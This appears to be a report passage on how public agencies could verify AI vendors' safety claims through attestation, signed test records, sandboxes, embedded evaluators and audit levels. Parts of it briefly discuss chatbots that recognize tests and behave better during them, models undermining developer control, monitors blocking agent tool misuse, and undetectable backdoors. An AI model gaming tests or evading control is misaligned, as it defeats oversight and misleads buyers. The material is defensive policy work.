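A legal safe harbor protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend one for good-faith auditors and safety researchers who follow established practices. Extending it to vendors would be risky, because a pass on 10,000 conversations in English could then protect a vendor from a lawsuit over advice its model gave a teenager in Spanish. A narrower protection makes more sense and would give vendors less reason to hide bad results. A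 vendor that promptly discloses a failed run would face no penalty for the failure itself, but would remain liable for harm and for false statements.

A voluntary standard is the quickest form to introduce, but vendors with poor results can ignore it. The other three forms still depend on one, because a law or contract has to refer to an agreed format.

It would be sensible to agree on the format first, then use it in contracts for a few high-stakes services, and consider a mandate only after comparing incidents at agencies that did and didn't require reports. No one had made such a comparison when the White House dropped its software attestations.

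### Proposals for the format

Wasi and colleagues propose a signed "risk manifest" that software can read and compare with others. Their worked example is for an imaginary system that screens job applicants. The manifest includes a digest of the model, results from 50,000 test items and the system's prohibited uses. It lists the lowest ratio of selection rates between age groups as 0.82, against a limit of 0.80. It also includes a plan to turn off automatic ranking if problems arise and show recruiters only text summaries.

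A buyer could use much of this, but the example would not satisfy the specimen contract. It gives the test data's name and size but no digest, and it has no entries for the grading program, earlier attempts or an expiry date. The company signs it with its own key. A signature can't make the figures true, so Wasi and colleagues want independent testers to rerun evaluations on the same data. They would also revoke a certificate when monitoring results from actual use diverge from the certified values. The agency could do something similar by treating a rise in reported incidents as grounds for a new test.

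They expect large public buyers to start requiring such manifests within one or two years, cloud companies to settle on a format in about three, and formal standards bodies to follow in four or five. The first estimate looks optimistic. They cite software bills of materials as proof that purchasing rules can spread a format, but US agencies were never generally required to demand these bills.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes separate signed records for the training data, the weights, any compressed copy, the deployed system and each output. Every record contains a digest of the one before it, so an investigator can trace a single answer back to the training data. The proposal explicitly leaves out checks on behavior, so the records could show which model gave the dangerous advice but not how often that model does so.

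Sharif's proposal is an individual internet draft, meaning that one person submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force. This version expired on October 2, 2026, and neither it nor the three companion drafts it cites on AI agents' messages and audit records is an adopted standard. A contract shouldn't require compliance with the draft, but could borrow individual ideas from it. For example, the draft gives each signed output a sequence number. If a laboratory numbered its test runs the same way, a gap in the numbers would show that a run was missing.

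Sharif recommends that a provider remove an old key from its public list about 30 days after replacing it and keep the key in its archive. This needs changing for public use, because an agency investigating an answer from last year would have to ask the provider for the key. The agency should save a copy of each key when it first relies on that key.

### When the agency is the one under scrutiny

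Public bodies also use AI to judge people, and those people may want evidence of their own. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, a funding agency keeps its scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to the AI that scores them. A rejected applicant may suspect that the agency used a different rubric or changed the score afterward.

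Under the proposed design, a trusted execution environment signs a bundle that ties each application to the approved model, the approved rubric, the model's output and an independently certified time. An appeals board can check the bundle without showing the applicant the rubric. A human panel makes the funding decision and records where it disagreed with the model, so the agency can keep checking the model's quality.

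The bundle can't show that the rubric was fair. The agency also has a conflict of interest if it keeps the list of approved models and rubrics, so the paper favors having an independent body hold it. The paper also suggests lighter checks for small grants and full hardware attestation for large ones. The health agency could likewise reserve the full specimen for chatbots that could cause serious harm.

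### What critics would say

A vendor could satisfy every term and still supply a dangerous chatbot. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines recognized emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. A chatbot might also recognize tests and behave better during them, even if nobody programmed it to. Testing with secret, realistic conversations makes this harder, and incident reports can expose a large gap between test results and real use, but neither can rule it out. The agency should treat a pass as permission to start the service, and keep monitoring it afterward.

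Small vendors have good reason to object to the cost of testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) puts the median value of state AI contracts in one collection at about $1 million. If a test cost $30,000, four a year over a three-year contract would cost $360,000, more than a third of that median. Ten agencies could split this and pay $36,000 each, but only if they all used the same system prompt and filters. For less risky uses, accepting one report a year would be better. Wasi and colleagues reply that small companies already suffer from having to satisfy many incompatible rules. That is true for a company selling in several countries, but it doesn't answer the objection of one that sells only to its own state.

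The developer of an open model may have no contract with the agency and no reason to sign anything, so the duty should fall on whoever runs the model for the public. Open models are easier to check than closed ones, because anyone can compute an open model's digest and repeat its test. An agency that runs the model itself would hire the laboratory directly. No developer would be obliged to tell the agency about new weaknesses, so it would have to watch for them or pay somebody else to.

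A rule that accepted only hardware evidence would also make Intel, AMD and NVIDIA gatekeepers of public contracts. The agency can avoid this by stating what the vendor must prove and accepting several kinds of proof. Zero-knowledge proofs would be adequate for occasional checks, and if the model is public, a trusted contractor could rerun a sample of its answers. The grant-evaluation paper recommends using several makers' TEEs for high-stakes decisions, which reduces dependence on any one company but costs more.

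Finally, a contract can preserve a bad test for years. The Federation of American Scientists found that some state AI contracts last a decade or more. States also share contracts to save work, so one poor clause can bind many agencies. The specimen therefore lets the agency replace the test. Vendors would reasonably worry that a good product could suddenly fail because the new test is harder. To prevent that, the laboratory should run both tests on the current version before the switch, and the agency should reset the pass mark if the new conversations are simply more difficult.

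### Testing by governments

The agency's own test has a great advantage over any attestation because the agency can read the answers. It may notice that the chatbot is technically safe but cold, or that the chatbot keeps recommending a helpline that has closed. Few agencies have the staff to do this well, so a central government laboratory could test the same model for all of them.

NIST has started grading models in selected areas on exclusive data through its AI Technology Evaluation (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A government tester doesn't depend on a vendor's fees and can compare competing models on the same unseen questions. If NIST signed each grade together with the model's digest, an agency could check that the grade belonged to the version being offered.

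The EU's AI Act requires every member state to establish at least one regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting where companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a prototype sandbox that runs inside TEEs. Before an AI agent acts, the system lists the tools the task requires and the privacy rules that apply. A monitor blocks anything outside the list and adds each decision to a signed record, which regulators in several countries can check without seeing the model's weights. Producing the evidence slowed the system by less than 1%.

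This could be useful if the health agency's chatbot also booked appointments, since the monitor could stop it from emailing a patient's details to a stranger. But the check against privacy law relies on another language model's judgment, so a validly signed record could still contain a wrong verdict.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can test only what a company gives them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss risks from its earlier use inside the company and from weak internal procedures. Evaluators who work on site can examine both. The main weakness of the specimen's record of runs is that a vendor can leave out failed tests, which on-site evaluators might find.

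Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, that it had started giving employee-like access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

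METR's assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic shows what such access can reveal. Over eleven weeks beginning on August 12, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In its related *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR reached two conclusions that a failure rate on a chatbot test could not have supported. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

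METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. METR could publish a signed digest of the full report, as developers could for reports they redact under California's SB 53, but the committee still couldn't judge the redacted evidence.

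OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will look for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them during training, testing or internal use.

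Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, may ask for redactions and bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It will also use AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, to describe its working conditions. If Transluce signed that description together with digests of the released models it examined, the health agency could see whether the assessment covered the chatbot it was about to buy.

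### Grading the audit itself

A buyer also needs to know how far to trust an auditor's conclusion. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which former OpenAI policy chief Miles Brundage launched in January (Fortune, 2026), has proposed four AI Assurance Levels. Brundage and colleagues define the first as the best of current practice, with auditors relying heavily on what the company tells them about a particular system. At the second level, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more private information and look at the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

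The levels would stop a vendor from presenting a week of interviews as equivalent to months of inspection. An audit can also cover management quality and the security of the model's weights, which a test of the chatbot can't measure. Brundage and colleagues want public buyers to require audits, especially in health and defense. They also want each finding to state its assumptions and lapse automatically if any assumption fails. Signing would help, because a program could compare the digests in the audit with those of the running system and flag the finding as soon as they differed. The program couldn't detect a collapse in the company's safety culture, so a person would still have to recheck that.

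### What a buyer could require soon

| Claim | Could the agency require it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| These files are the ones the laboratory tested | Now, for models the agency or its contractor runs | Anyone with the files can compute the digest |
| This version failed this many times on this test | Now | Laboratories can already count and sign; the agency can repeat part of the test |
| This is every run at the approved laboratories | Now | The laboratories can log each run before it starts |
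| The vendor ran no other tests | Only as an officer's statement | Nothing outside the company can prove it |
| The hosted chatbot is running the tested version | As an officer's statement now, and with hardware evidence once vendors offer it | The technology works, but the leading hosted services don't sell it |
| A particular model produced every public answer | Signed records once vendors offer them; mathematical proofs only for samples | Even with the newest systems, a proof takes dozens of times as much computing as the answer |
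| The chatbot will fail this rarely with real users | No | Real conversations differ from the test and change over time |
| The chatbot has no backdoor or unknown jailbreak | No | No amount of testing can establish it |

The agency could put the first three claims in its next contract and ask bidders when they expect to supply hardware evidence. If enough public buyers ask the same question, vendors will have a commercial reason to answer it.
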